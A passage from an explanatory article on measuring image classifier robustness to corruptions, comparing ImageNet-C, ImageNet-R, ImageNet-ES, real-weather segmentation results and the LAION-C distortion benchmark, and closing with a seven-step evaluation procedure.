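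For each model, Taori and colleagues calculated effective robustness, the accuracy beyond what its clean accuracy predicts. Among models with robustness training or extra data, robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted results on new photographs better than the average across corruptions did. But training on brightness changes or Gaussian blur did not make models substantially more robust on new photographs, so the link does not seem to be causal. Training on far more data helped most, though inconsistently. *ImageNet-D* similarly reports that pretraining on a larger dataset helps with its generated images, on which the augmentations did not help.

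Hendrycks and colleagues replied with tests on the 1,000 blurry Flickr photographs described earlier, where every method that helped on ImageNet-C helped too. They also collected ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Combining DeepAugment with AugMix lowered ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%. Its error on ordinary photographs of the same classes hardly changed (7.9% to 8.0%), so better accuracy in general can't explain the gain.

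Their results on other real changes agree with Taori's. They trained networks on images of shopfronts in North America and tested them on shopfronts in France. The ordinary network's error was 56.7%, about double its usual rate. AugMix lowered this only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. On clothing photographed from new viewpoints or partly hidden, no method improved results much more than its better score on ordinary images would predict.

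Taori and colleagues found that DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. So the two groups largely agree about the measurements and differ over which kinds of change should count. ImageNetV2 consists of new photographs, most of them presumably sharp and well lit, so there is no obvious reason why training on distorted images would help with them. Mintun and colleagues similarly suggest that gains carry over to real images when those images resemble the artificial corruptions. This is plausible, but the blurry photographs are weak evidence for it.

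### Real cameras and real weather

More recent tests fill some of these gaps. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, which contains 202,000 photographs of 2,000 pictures from TinyImageNet. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the researchers showed each picture on a monitor and photographed it with the room lights on and off. Under each lighting condition, they took five shots with automatic exposure and 27 with fixed settings, one for each combination of three sensor sensitivities, three shutter speeds and three apertures. A second set, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, uses printed pictures and six kinds of lighting. Printed pictures are more realistic because they reflect the room's light, whereas a monitor emits its own.

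The camera settings run from ISO 250 to 16,000, with shutter speeds from 1/4 to 1/1000 of a second and apertures from f/5 to f/16. By the usual exposure arithmetic, the brightest combination records about 160,000 times as much signal as the darkest, so many of the pictures must be close to solid white or solid black. A low average on this test could mean that a classifier is fragile or that the pictures are unreadable, and the results for each setting are needed to tell which.

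*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* finds that existing digital augmentations do not cover these changes. Training on the camera images together with ordinary augmentations improved robustness, including on conventional benchmarks. It also explores controlling the camera itself. For a fixed installation, this can be the simplest defence, since a better exposure removes the corruption before the image reaches any software.

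Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Suppress and Diversify, a method that keeps a network's most stable early filters, on artificial corruptions and real bad weather. They applied it to six segmentation networks, which label every pixel and are scored by their percentage overlap with the correct regions. On street scenes with artificial corruptions (Cityscapes-C), the method raised all six scores, by about 4 points on average. On ACDC, a collection of street scenes in real fog, rain, snow and darkness, the average gain was under one point.

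| Network | Gain, artificial corruptions | Gain, real conditions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| PSPNet | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Mask2Former | 6.3 | −0.2 |
| CCNet | 4.0 | −0.3 |
| DANet | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| GCNet | 3.5 | 3.8 |

The network that gained most on artificial corruptions got slightly worse in real conditions. The two columns are not quite comparable, because Cityscapes-C includes noise and compression, which ACDC is not designed to test. The task is also not classification. Even so, a builder who read only the first column would have expected the method to help far more in real conditions.

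### LAION-C and web-scale training

ImageNet-C rests on the assumption that the network learned from clean images, which was roughly true of networks trained on ImageNet alone. The assumption fails for networks pretrained on collections such as LAION, which contain hundreds of millions or billions of largely unfiltered web images, many of them already blurred, noisy or heavily compressed.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C can therefore no longer show whether such a network generalises. They easily found similar pictures in LAION by searching for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms. They also measured FID, the distance between the features of two image collections, which was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and their own test set.

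For that test set, they invented six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web:

- **Mosaic:** the program divides the image into tiles and replaces each with a patch from another picture of similar average colour.
- **Glitched:** it shifts random regions sideways and moves the colour channels apart.
- **Vertical lines:** it redraws the image as short, bent strokes, each in the average colour of its area.
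- **Geometric shapes:** it scatters 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other shapes over the picture.
- **Stickers:** it pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- **Luminance checkerboard:** it brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14 × 14 grid.

Li and colleagues applied each distortion at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet test images, grouped into 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and chair, producing 131,040 pictures. They set the highest strength so that either people or a medium-sized vision transformer would do no better than chance.

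They then tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who gave 11,400 answers in total. People saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two more seconds to click on one of 16 icons. This test was easier for people than the 2018 comparison between people and networks, which showed each picture for a fifth of a second.

One objection is that the distortions might destroy too much of the image for any classifier to succeed. To test this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer, ViT-H, on over 336,000 training images with the same six distortions. The table shows its accuracy before and after fine-tuning, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50, EVA-G (the model with the best average) and people. All figures are percentages averaged over the five distortion strengths.

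| Distortion | ResNet-50 | ViT-H | ViT-H, fine-tuned | EVA-G | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0 | 45.2 | 80.6 | 48.8 | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| Vertical lines | 18.8 | 51.2 | 93.6 | 53.6 | 43.6 | 55.3 |
| Glitched | 20.8 | 69.8 | 96.8 | 70.8 | 71.0 | 78.7 |
| Luminance | 23.4 | 88.2 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 53.1 | 63.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 21.2 | 64.4 | 89.8 | 81.0 | 34.3 | 40.4 |
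| Stickers | 7.0 | 24.6 | 67.4 | 53.4 | 29.1 | 35.7 |
| All six | 19.9 | 57.3 | 87.7 | 67.5 | 47.0 | 55.2 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on every distortion, for example from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, so the distorted images still contain usable information. Accuracy on undistorted images hardly changed (99.8% to 99.2%). Li and colleagues intend the fine-tuning only as a check and ask others not to train on the distortions.

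The best models match or beat people. EVA-G is far more accurate than the best person on luminance, shapes and stickers. It is less accurate on mosaics and glitched images, although a related model, EVA02-L, reaches 78.2% on glitched images, nearly matching the best person. The ResNet-50 is close to chance (6.25%) on stickers, despite 81.2% accuracy on clean ImageNet.

The comparison somewhat favours the models. Each person saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best person" on each distortion is the best of about six people, while the best model was chosen from a much larger group. But the average person is also well behind EVA-G on four of the six, and the gaps on luminance, shapes and stickers are too large for selection to explain.

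Li and colleagues also tested two general-purpose models that accept images on part of the set. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50.2%. Both date from 2024 and newer models have replaced them, so these scores don't show what such models can do in 2026. In one mistake, GPT-4o labelled a mosaic of a piece of fruit "butterfly" because many of the small tiles showed butterflies.

### Familiarity or generalisation

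A web-trained network's good score on ImageNet-C could come from having seen blur and noise in training, or from a more general ability to handle damaged images. Results on LAION-C give some support to the second explanation, because the best models also do well on its distortions, which they have almost certainly not seen. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rankings on the two benchmarks had a Kendall correlation of 0.66, which means that about 83% of model pairs were in the same order on both. The agreement should have been much weaker if ImageNet-C scores reflected only familiarity with its corruptions.

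The evidence for exposure is also indirect. LAION contains blurred pictures that the network could have learned from, but this does not establish how much they helped. Li and colleagues treat the greater difficulty of LAION-C as a sign that it is less familiar, but they chose the corruption strengths to make it difficult. FID may also rise simply because the pictures are more heavily damaged.

Pretraining on more web images does not always give a lower mCE. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a large vision transformer (ViT-L/14) pretrained on two billion LAION images had an mCE of 48.3 on ImageNet-C. A similar model (ViT-L/16) pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million images, had an mCE of 39.7, although it was less accurate on clean images. For the smaller ViT-B/16, the order was reversed, with 50.3 for LAION and 61.8 for ImageNet-21k. The training methods differed as well as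 the pretraining data, so these comparisons can't isolate its effect.

High accuracy on LAION-C does not imply that the models see as people do. Li and colleagues measured whether models and people fail on the same pictures, using

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If both are right 60% of the time, chance alone gives $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$. An observed agreement of 0.66 would then give $\kappa\approx0.29$. Across the models, $\kappa$ was at most about 0.45, far from the value of 1 that identical mistakes would give.

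One likely reason is that the models use the background. At the highest strength, the stickers hide about 92% of the object, yet some models still identify it, probably from the sea or grass that remains visible. Relying on the background is legitimate on a benchmark but risky in use, because objects can appear in unusual settings, such as a boat on a trailer.

A classifier's familiarity with blur is a real advantage if the camera produces blur, but it isn't evidence of how the classifier will handle corruptions that nobody planned for. LAION-C provides better evidence of that. However, its distortions are deliberately unlike anything a camera produces, so a good score on it can't replace a test in fog.

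### A test procedure

The following steps would make a result on unseen corruptions easier to trust.

1. **Declare the overlap.** The report on a defence should list every augmentation and pretraining dataset, and name the training operation closest to each test corruption. Minimal sample distance can help to find it. If the network learned from unfiltered web images, the tester should count ordinary blur, noise and compression as seen.

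2. **Separate validation and test corruptions before tuning.** The two groups should look unlike each other, which rules out using ImageNet-C's four extra types to tune for its other 15. One workable split is to tune on ImageNet-C and run ImageNet-C-bar once at the end. The split matters in practice: AugMix and Patch Gaussian differ by 0.1 points of error on ImageNet-C and by 4.2 on ImageNet-C-bar.

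3. **Train a matching baseline.** The tester should train both networks with several random seeds if possible, and apply the corruptions to both in the same way.

4. **Report each type at several severities.** The ViT-H's average of 45.2% on mosaics hides a fall from 89.0% at the mildest strength to 14.7% at the strongest. Raw errors should accompany any mCE. Giving the median gain beside the mean, or the mean without the two most improved types, shows whether a few types carry the result.

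5. **Check the confidence as well as the label.** Wang and colleagues found that many accurate networks are badly calibrated on corrupted images. VOLO-D5 has an mCE of 42.9 on ImageNet-C, one of the best in their comparison, but the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is more than twice AlexNet's.

6. **Photograph real scenes with the camera that will be used.** Taking each scene in good conditions and again in poor light, with motion or through a dirty lens keeps the objects the same, so the tester can attribute a loss of accuracy to the conditions. A thousand photographs fix an accuracy near 60% to within about three points either way. Someone should also look through the worst pictures and set aside any that no person could label.

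7. **Retire the test corruptions after using them to make a choice.** If an engineer compares five defences on ImageNet-C-bar and keeps the winner, its score there is slightly flattering, and a fair estimate needs corruptions that played no part in the decision.
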